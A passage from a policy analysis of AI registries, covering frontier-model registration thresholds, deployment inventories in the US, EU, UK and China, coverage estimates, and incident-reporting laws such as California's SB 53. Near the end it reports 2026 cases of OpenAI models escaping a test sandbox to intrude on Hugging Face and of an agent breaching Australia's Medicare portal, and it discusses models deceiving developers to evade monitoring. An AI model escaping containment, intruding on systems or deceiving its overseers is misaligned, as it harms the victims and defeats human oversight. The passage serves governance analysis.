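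The European threshold is ten times lower and covers many more models. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues knew of no model above 10^26 operations. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25, a number that must have grown since. Counts above 10^26 are less certain because leading developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders estimate it. For American developers, the best guide is a remark by a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act that the bill concerns a "handful of companies", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

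### A fine of 0.07 per cent

At 1,000 dollars a day, a company that ignored New York's register for a whole year would owe 365,000 dollars. That is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, with revenue just above 500 million dollars, and less than 0.004 per cent for a company with revenue of 10 billion. McKernon and colleagues point to European privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. For a company with turnover of 500 million dollars, the maximum would be 20 million, about 55 times the New York penalty for a full year.

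Section 1428 sets its own daily penalty for failing to file or to correct false information, although it does not rule out other penalties under the RAISE Act. Press reports make the penalty sound much larger. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the portal to the act's general fines, which are up to 1 million dollars, and up to 3 million for repeat offences.

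Registering also costs money, because large developers share the expense of administering the act. If that expense were 8 million dollars a year, split equally among eight developers, each would pay 1 million. A company could otherwise save money by paying the fine instead of registering, so the law lets the office charge non-filers their unpaid share as well as the fine. If one developer stayed out and the office had to recover the 8 million from the other seven, each would pay about 1.14 million and would have a good reason to report the missing company.

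Even so, the leading developers will probably file. There are few of them, and they are well known, so anyone who compares the published list with the news would notice a missing name. A company that operated its models in New York without filing would also be openly breaking the law, which could worry investors and large customers far more than the penalty of 1,000 dollars a day. The form also requires little information that a rich company would pay that penalty to hide, except perhaps the names of some owners.

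These reasons apply less to a company whose status is unclear. If outsiders don't know how much computation went into a model, they can't tell whether its developer should have registered.

### Later training and distilled models

The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 in later training has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, possibly after its release. Developers therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

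Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens, and the computation for producing text at 2 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a teacher with 10^12 parameters writes 10^12 tokens, and a student with 10^11 parameters trains on 10^13 tokens, including the teacher's:

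teacher's writing: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24

student's training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

Even if the law counts both, the total is 8 × 10^24, which is 8 per cent of the American threshold and also below the European one. The computation used to train the teacher does not count towards the student.

| Imaginary model | Operations counted | Frontier model under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
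| Trained in a single run | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Trained below the threshold, then improved by the same developer | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Downloaded by a start-up that adds a little training | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Apparently yes, but the start-up is too small to register |
| Distilled from a frontier model | 8 × 10^24 | No |

The bill's drafters knew about distillation. A government emergency order against a dangerous model also covers later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. But this rule applies only to emergency orders, and it mainly binds the developer named in the order and companies connected with it. The 2024 proposal has a threshold of only 10^23 operations for models with dangerous capabilities, so it would include a distilled model if tests showed that the model made, for example, a biological weapon easier to build. But McKernon and colleagues admit that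 such tests were not yet reliable.

Any fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation required halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt harmless models but could not add smaller models that had become dangerous.

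### Four estimates of coverage

New York's register lists companies, so if its purpose is to reveal models, its real coverage is zero. The first estimate below therefore concerns developers. The other three are for a hypothetical American register of models that follows the 2024 proposal. The columns give low, central and high values for the shares within the definition (D), recognised (R), filed (F), and accurate and on time (A). All the values are judgements (J).

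| Group | D | R | F | A | Real coverage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developers, in New York's register | 0.7, 0.85, 1 (J) | 0.95, 1, 1 (J) | 0.9, 0.97, 1 (J) | 0.7, 0.9, 1 (J) | 42, 74, 100 |
| Publicly released US models | 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 (J) | 0.9, 0.97, 1 (J) | 0.9, 0.95, 1 (J) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 (J) | 20, 52, 90 |
| Models used only inside US companies, if the law covered them | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 (J) | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 (J) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 9, 34, 77 |
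| Foreign, open-weight or derived models | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 (J) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 (J) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 1, 5, 31 |

For developers, the denominator is every American company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and does business in New York. Some would be missing, mainly because of the revenue test. Developers should file at least as often as foreign owners of British property (90 per cent). An AI company's list of owners might name an investment fund but not the people behind it, as some British entries name only a trustee, so the low value for accuracy is 0.7. With only eight developers, 74 per cent would mean about six good entries, and a single company would change the result by more than 12 percentage points.

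The second group consists of models that American companies trained themselves and offer to the public but don't let anyone download. Coverage is the share of these models that the registry records, counting only those at least as capable as the first models trained with 10^26 operations. Developers would file for nearly all the models the law covered, since customers would check. The registry would miss more because efficient models fall below the thresholds and because developers could file entries with little detail, grouping many versions into one family and describing their training data vaguely.

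For models used only inside companies, coverage under the 2024 proposal is zero, because developers would file only before public release. The table shows what might happen if the law required an entry once training ended. D is slightly higher than for released models because companies are likely to use their largest models internally first. The other shares are lower because engineers save many versions during training and may disagree about which is a new model, and because no customer or journalist would notice a missing entry. An employee who speaks up may be the only check on whether developers file. The central value for filing is still 0.75, well above the hospitals' 33 per cent, because developers have far less to keep track of.

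The fourth group includes every comparably capable model available in the United States that comes from abroad, is open to download, or derives from another model. Most derived models would fall below the thresholds. Small developers may not know the rules, and a foreign company with no American office has little reason to fear a fine. Requiring customers to check that a model is registered would help with large businesses, but not with people who download models at home. Once copies are circulating, the original developer cannot withdraw them or report what others have made from them.

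Researchers could test the second estimate by comparing the register with a separate list of releases, such as Epoch AI's. The comparison would probably make the register look more complete than it is, because both lists would depend on what companies announce.

### Whether to register at all

A list of eight famous companies gives the public little information it could not get from a newspaper, but the developers' statements add some, such as the main owners of private companies and a person who must answer official questions. McKernon and colleagues also note that registration is often the first step in holding a company legally responsible, because it identifies who can receive court papers. That matters more for an obscure or foreign developer than for a famous one, and obscure developers are the most likely to be missing from the registry.

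Officials would learn much more from a register of models, but it would also carry more risk. Details of how companies train and protect their models would be valuable to competitors and thieves, and a central database would put them all in one place. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the information confidential and publish only enough for customers to check that a model is registered. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, and outsiders could not check most of what developers filed.

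Developers may also fear that registration will lead to stricter rules. McKernon and colleagues write that the registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list among its benefits that it could support licences, audits and compulsory off-switches. A developer could reasonably expect later burdens. The trial in Malawi suggests that a government would get fuller entries if it kept registration separate from stricter rules, although a register that can never lead to action is of little use to a regulator.

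The best argument for listing models comes from the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one in internal use, but the order would have to identify the model. The bill would have large developers send the government summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months. These might mention the model, but they would not be a full list of models. Adding the name, training computation and status of every frontier model, whether or not the public can use it, to the disclosure statement would take a developer perhaps a few hours a year. The list would still miss most distilled and foreign models, so officials should not take a model's absence from it as a sign that the model is harmless.

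## A registry of AI deployments

A registry of deployments could show which employers use AI to rank job applicants and which offices use it to assess benefit claims. A list of models cannot show this, because one frontier model can power thousands of AI products, each of which may have thousands of customers. The registry would count each organisation and each purpose separately, so a bank that uses one chatbot both to answer customers and to sort job applications would have two deployments.

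No existing scheme counts deployments in quite this way.

| Scheme | One entry stands for | Who files |
|---|---|---|
| EU database (planned) | A system, or a public body's use of one | Providers and public bodies |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | An algorithmic tool | Central government bodies |
| US federal inventory | A "use case" within an agency | Federal agencies |
| New York City hiring law | A published audit of a hiring tool | Employers |
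| Chinese filings | An algorithm or generative AI service | Companies that offer it to the public |

These units can give very different totals. Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants to 400 private employers and 20 public bodies in the EU. Even if everybody obeyed the law, the EU database would hold only one entry for the tool and 20 for the public bodies, because private users do not have to register. It would therefore name the user in about 5 per cent of the 420 deployments. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, on the trial version of the site, nevertheless promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

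The UK's unit of registration, the algorithmic tool, is looser. *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines it as a product, application or device that helps with a specific problem, and calls the term deliberately broad. Two departments that buy the same software could reasonably file one shared record or one each.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make counting harder still. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An office might give an agent invoices to process in March and staff complaints to answer in June. Its manager could in good faith count this as one deployment or several, and may not notice that the second task falls under a different rule.

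### The European database

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics and law enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name, called the provider, must register before doing so. The entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works, and states whether it is still on the market. Public bodies must also register their own use of a high-risk system and summarise their assessment of its effects on people's rights.

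Most of this information will be public and searchable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026). Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can see. Systems that help run roads or supply water, gas and electricity go into national registers instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices does not have to be registered in the database unless its purpose is also listed in Annex III.

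In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk AI, which moved the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty to register is in a later section that kept its original date. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, points out that companies may therefore have had to register from August 2026, although the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. The postponed sections also contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so companies may have a duty to register systems under a definition that does not yet apply.

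Many systems will stay out of the database even after that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will apply to systems on the market before December 2027 only if their providers substantially modify them after that. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never modified. A company with a hiring tool nearly ready for sale therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and change it as little as possible. This gap should shrink as companies redesign their software.

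### Judging one's own system

A provider can also decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. A tool that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. An Annex III system that profiles people, for example by scoring applicants on their personal traits, is always high-risk.

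No official approves the provider's decision that its system is exempt beforehand. The provider writes down its reasons, registers the system as exempt and starts selling it. It then avoids the risk management, testing and documentation that the act requires for as long as a high-risk system is on sale. If companies respond to lasting burdens as business owners in Malawi did, many will look hard for a way to claim the exemption.

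In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending registration for exempt systems. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The EU's two data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), warned that the change would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds to avoid public scrutiny. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the proposal was dropped during the negotiations.

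Registration matters here because it records the decision. An inspector can search for every recruitment tool whose provider claims it performs a narrow procedural task, pick the least plausible claims and ask for the written reasons. Without the entries, inspectors would first have to discover that the tools existed. Article 80 of the act allows authorities to fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Employers considering buying a tool can also check what its provider has claimed. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists such checks by users among the reasons the two bodies gave for keeping the duty to register.

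The amendment weakened these entries. The public will still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but providers no longer have to summarise why their system qualifies for the exemption or list the countries where they sell it. If a provider concludes that its system does not belong in Annex III at all, there will be no entry for it. The Commission has drafted guidelines to make the boundary clearer. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that their examples are not exhaustive and that it was unclear when the Commission would finish the guidelines.

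### What governments list about themselves

Public bodies should be the easiest deployers to register, since a government can order them to file. The United States began its inventory with an executive order in 2020, and Congress later required it by law. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries for 2025, 105 per cent more than in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 69 per cent for the same period. The first uses a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second uses about 2,130, probably because some agencies filed or added entries after the first count.

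Much of the growth came from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a NASA spokeswoman as saying that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects after the reporting requirements changed. If NASA, a well-funded agency with many engineers, really had about 425 uses in both years, its 2024 inventory covered roughly 4 per cent of them. The 425 figure is the closest thing to an independent count of actual uses for any part of the American inventory.

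Other growth was probably real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies' entries for generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total entries rose from 571 to 1,110.

The inventory also includes many entries that are not deployments. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 9 per cent had already ended, and most of the rest were still in preparation.

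The inventory leaves out some of the most important uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report. The inventory also excludes AI that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up in 2025, brought into other agencies. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department has acknowledged its own list is incomplete because it withheld some information.

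Ordinary commercial software is probably the largest gap. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls it impracticable to report every use of such software individually. Agencies only have to certify that they have such uses, unless a use is high-impact. An OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the main federal agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Those employees may use it for hundreds of purposes, none of which needs a separate entry.

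Britain started later and has published far fewer records. The government launched its standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government in 2025. There were only 33 published records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The British total is smaller than the American one partly because the standard covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people.

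The same article reports that departments met a promise to publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March 2025. This is 100 per cent coverage only of the departments' own list, so a tool that nobody identified is missing from both the records and the total. Tanzania's birth registration programme made a similar claim when it compared the number of registered children with its own target. The promise also left out the many public bodies attached to departments, and there is no outside count to check the departments' coverage against.

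Requiring publication does not guarantee useful information either. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or uninformative.

### How American agencies use their own exit

The American inventory is an early indication of how Europe's self-assessment may work. Agencies must label a use as high-impact if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on people. They must then test and monitor the system and offer people a way to appeal. From April 2026 they had to meet these requirements or stop using the system. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label.

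Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. They listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but judged that these particular uses were not. If the two groups include every use that might have needed safeguards, agencies exempted about one in five (110 of 555).

Brookings also matched entries from 2024 and 2025. Of 207 uses that had the older label for risky systems, 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses moved the other way. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency argued that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

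Some of these judgements may be right. But almost any agency can say that an official makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that the phrase could serve as a loophole. Europe's test of whether a system "materially" influences a decision is wider, but it also depends on how much the provider thinks people rely on the output. Outsiders could count the 110 exempted uses only because agencies had to list them. If the inventory had left them out, the public would have seen 445 high-impact uses and no sign of any dispute.

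Even correctly labelled entries were often incomplete. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

### Hiring tools in New York and public launches in China

New York City requires private employers to disclose some AI deployments but lets them decide for themselves whether the law applies. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff must have the tools audited every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Each employer posts the audit on its own website, so there is no central list.

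*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent). These figures do not show what share of the employers subject to the law published an audit, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a tool the law covers. That share was 5 per cent if all 391 did, but 90 per cent if only 20 did. The law applies only where a tool largely determines or replaces human judgement, and an employer that decides its tool does less than this doesn't have to publish anything. Unlike a European provider, it doesn't have to register that decision either.

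A later audit suggests that many of the silent employers were not exempt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants have no easy way to learn that software was involved.

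China ties registration to a service's launch. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, and in practice it cannot launch the service until it has done both. An older rule for recommendation algorithms with similar influence allows companies to file up to ten working days after launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year. The total had roughly doubled by late 2025. Apps that only connect to a filed model go through a simpler registration.

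There is no independent count of Chinese services, but coverage of the large public ones is probably high. A company cannot hide a chatbot from officials while advertising it to millions of people, and an unfiled service risks being shut down. As with Britain's block on property sales, companies have to register to do the business they want to do. But the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a factory or hospital that uses AI internally need not appear in the filings.

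### Systems that change or end

A deployment can change substantially without anyone notifying the registry. The supplier may replace the underlying model, or staff may start using a summarising tool to decide which applicants to interview. European providers must keep their entries up to date, but they often cannot tell when a customer uses their product for a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, but a small firm that uses a chatbot to screen CVs is unlikely to know this.

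Tracking changes also requires a stable number for each entry. Some American agencies do not keep such numbers, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name. It could match only a little over 1,000 of the roughly 2,130 uses from 2024. Some of the rest may have ended, and others may have been renamed.

Entries for retired AI systems build up slowly, like those for untraceable centenarians in Japan's family registers. If organisations retire 10 per cent of their AI systems each year and never report it, then after five years 41 per cent of the entries filed in the first year will describe retired systems (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). The European entry has a field for whether a system is still in service, but a company that has lost interest in a product has little reason to update that field. An annual inventory like the American one handles this better, because agencies go through the whole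 list each year. For private companies, entries could expire unless someone renews them. Ghanaian business owners disliked this kind of burden, so one click to confirm that nothing has changed would be better than a new form.

### Three estimates of coverage

The first estimate below covers AI in use anywhere in the US federal government, including in defence and in commercial software. The second covers private organisations' uses of AI in the areas of Annex III once the European rules apply. Private users do not register, so strictly the database will cover none of these uses. The estimate uses a more generous measure, under which a use is covered if the system behind it has an entry. The third applies the same measure to all uses of AI by organisations in the EU. The table has the same layout as the one for frontier models, and all its values are again judgements (J).

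| Group | D | R | F | A | Real coverage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government uses | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 (J) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 (J) | 2, 13, 51 |
| Private uses in high-risk areas, EU | 0.4, 0.65, 0.9 (J) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 (J) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 3, 19, 62 |
| All organisations' uses, EU | 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 (J) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 (J) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.2, 1, 10 |

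For the federal government, the definition causes more missed uses than any other factor, because it leaves out defence, intelligence and most everyday software. Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to report, so recognition is well below 1. An entry counts as accurate here if it correctly describes a use and its current status. If it also had to include all the required safeguard information, accuracy for high-impact uses would be below 15 per cent.

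For private high-risk uses, the definition excludes older systems that their providers never substantially modify. At the recognition step, the registry misses general-purpose tools that customers have put to a high-risk use, and systems whose providers convince themselves that Annex III does not apply. The central estimate for filing is lower than the 90 per cent for British property because most AI providers face nothing equivalent to a blocked sale. It is far above New York's 5 per cent because that figure includes employers that had nothing to publish.

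The dispute over exempt systems greatly affects this estimate. Suppose providers of 40 per cent of the uses within the definition declare their systems exempt. If the Commission's proposal had passed, those uses would have dropped out, and the central estimate would have fallen from 19 to 11 per cent.

The figure in the third row is low because few uses of AI fall into a high-risk area. An accounting firm that drafts letters with a chatbot has nothing to register. Lawmakers could widen the definition to include every use of AI, but then millions of small organisations would have to recognise and list their uses for no benefit to themselves. If they recognised 30 per cent of their uses, filed 20 per cent of those and got half of the entries right (J), coverage would rise only from 1 per cent to 3 per cent (1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5), despite the enormous amount of paperwork.

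### Entries made by somebody else

Birth registration in Tanzania rose when health workers who already saw newborns could register the births. Several companies and officials likewise already see AI deployments as part of their work, although each sees only some of them.

Government purchasing offices are the most promising place to enforce registration. A ministry could refuse to pay for an AI product until its contract number appears in the inventory, and the contract would supply most of the details. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72 per cent of the fully operational federal uses whose entries state who built them. Agencies built the other 28 per cent themselves, so even a perfect purchasing rule would have missed those. It would also miss free tools, and AI features added by updates to software the ministry bought years ago. The main objection is that another check could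 slow procurement, which Brookings already names as an obstacle to using AI in government. Filling in the entry automatically from the contract would keep the extra work small.

European public bodies will put similar pressure on their suppliers. A public body's entry must link to the provider's entry for the same system, so the body cannot finish registering until the provider has filed. Article 26 of the act also forbids public bodies from using a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. Neither rule pushes providers to register products they sell only to private companies.

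Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and access to AI models, know who their customers are and how much they use. There are few such companies, so a regulator could easily collect their reports. But a cloud company can see a customer's account and requests, and usually can't tell what the requests are for. To find out whether a customer is ranking job applicants, it would have to read confidential data, and businesses and privacy regulators would rightly object. Customers can also buy access through a reseller, in which case the reports would name the reseller instead, much as Britain's property register names trustees instead of the people they hold property for. Or they can avoid cloud companies altogether by running a freely available model on their own machines.

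These records would be more useful for estimating how many deployments should be registered than for adding entries to the registry. If cloud companies reported only how many business customers they had in each industry, a regulator could see, for example, that 3,000 recruitment agencies were paying for AI while the database had entries for 40 recruitment tools. Inspectors would then know where to run a survey, with little loss of privacy for anyone. The gap would not prove that anyone had broken the law, because many agencies may use the same tool or use AI only to write advertisements.

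App stores can enforce registration for products that the public downloads. Reuters reported in October 2023 that Apple had begun to require new apps in its Chinese store to show proof of a government filing. Such a requirement makes filing very hard to avoid, but it does not cover websites or software that a company uses internally. It also gives a government and one or two large companies the power to keep any app from the public. In China, filing is part of a system for controlling what people can read. A democratic government that copied the mechanism would need to make registration automatic on submission, so that no official could withhold it.

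The simplest way to find private high-risk uses may be to ask providers for their customer lists. In the earlier example, the company that sells the ranking tool invoices all 400 private employers and could add them to its entry in an afternoon. That would raise the share of deployments with a named user from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent without requiring any employer to file. Providers would object that rivals could use the lists to poach customers, and employers might not want applicants to know how they choose staff. Keeping the names in a section that only authorities can read would answer the providers' objection, but rejected applicants would still not know which employers had used the tool.

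## A registry of AI incidents

An event enters a register of AI incidents only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI system and is willing to report it. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications, for example, cannot report the software's mistakes. So far, lawmakers have mainly required developers to report the worst events themselves. California's duty took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

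### What developers have to report

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about every "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- death or injury after somebody gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
- harm from a catastrophic risk
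- death or injury after loss of control of a frontier model
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over a billion dollars' worth of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If no harm has happened, an incident is reportable only if the model deceived its developer.

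New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" sets a much lower bar, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. It includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the AI Act's reporting rules cover only high-risk systems (Article 73) and general-purpose models that the EU considers a large-scale risk (Article 55). A voluntary Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines for these general-purpose models, and Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them.

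| | California | New York | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems and, to some extent, their users | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authorities | EU AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
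| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No publication required | No publication required |

California and New York also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. In both states, no deadline applies to an incident the developer never notices. Both can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine repeat offenders more. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but do not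 face these fines.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes that duty as partly an early warning system. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The starting date is as unclear as the date for registering high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that this year's amendment did not change the act's general starting date, but few companies are likely to report before the definition of a high-risk system applies in December 2027.

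### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the AI agents involved ran on an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

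California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, as KQED found, but KQED's two reasons are weaker than they seem. KQED said the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, but a model deceiving its developer is also reportable, even if nobody is hurt. KQED also said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

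A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the escape. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment is not deception, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first. Unlike a European provider that exempts its own system, a developer that decides an event is not reportable does not have to record that decision anywhere.

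In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Assuming the effects were minor, California's definition would again cover the incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI.

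Australia did not learn of the breach for at least two months, far longer than a 15-day or 72-hour deadline. A short deadline might still not have helped, because it would have started only when OpenAI knew about the breach, and the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. New York's officials may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim.

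The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, would probably cover more events of this kind. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm and that developers would have 72 hours to report.

### Companies that publish nothing

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most other developers had published far less. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed none.

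These companies may have had fewer failures, or they may have missed some or chosen not to mention them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers quickly identified similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed, at other firms. A lack of published cases is therefore poor evidence of safety. Even the cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June may be partly due to the company searching those months most carefully.

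Suppose five developers each have 20 incidents in a year. If one publishes 19 and the others publish none, the public list covers 19 of 100 incidents, and the most open company looks like the only dangerous one. Similarly, the American nursing homes with the lowest published rates of serious falls had left out the largest share of their serious falls. Developers that compete for customers have a reason not to publish unless all of them have to.

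### Databases built from the news

Because official reports are confidential, researchers rely on public databases. Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in news articles and other documents, which human editors group into incidents. The database lists 362 incidents for 2025. It held 1,460 in all when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Only 123 named people had sent in 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about.

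The other large database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses language models to sort news stories. It held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 hazards that could have led to harm. Automation finds more events but also counts some twice. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news a month after an accident can become a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends.

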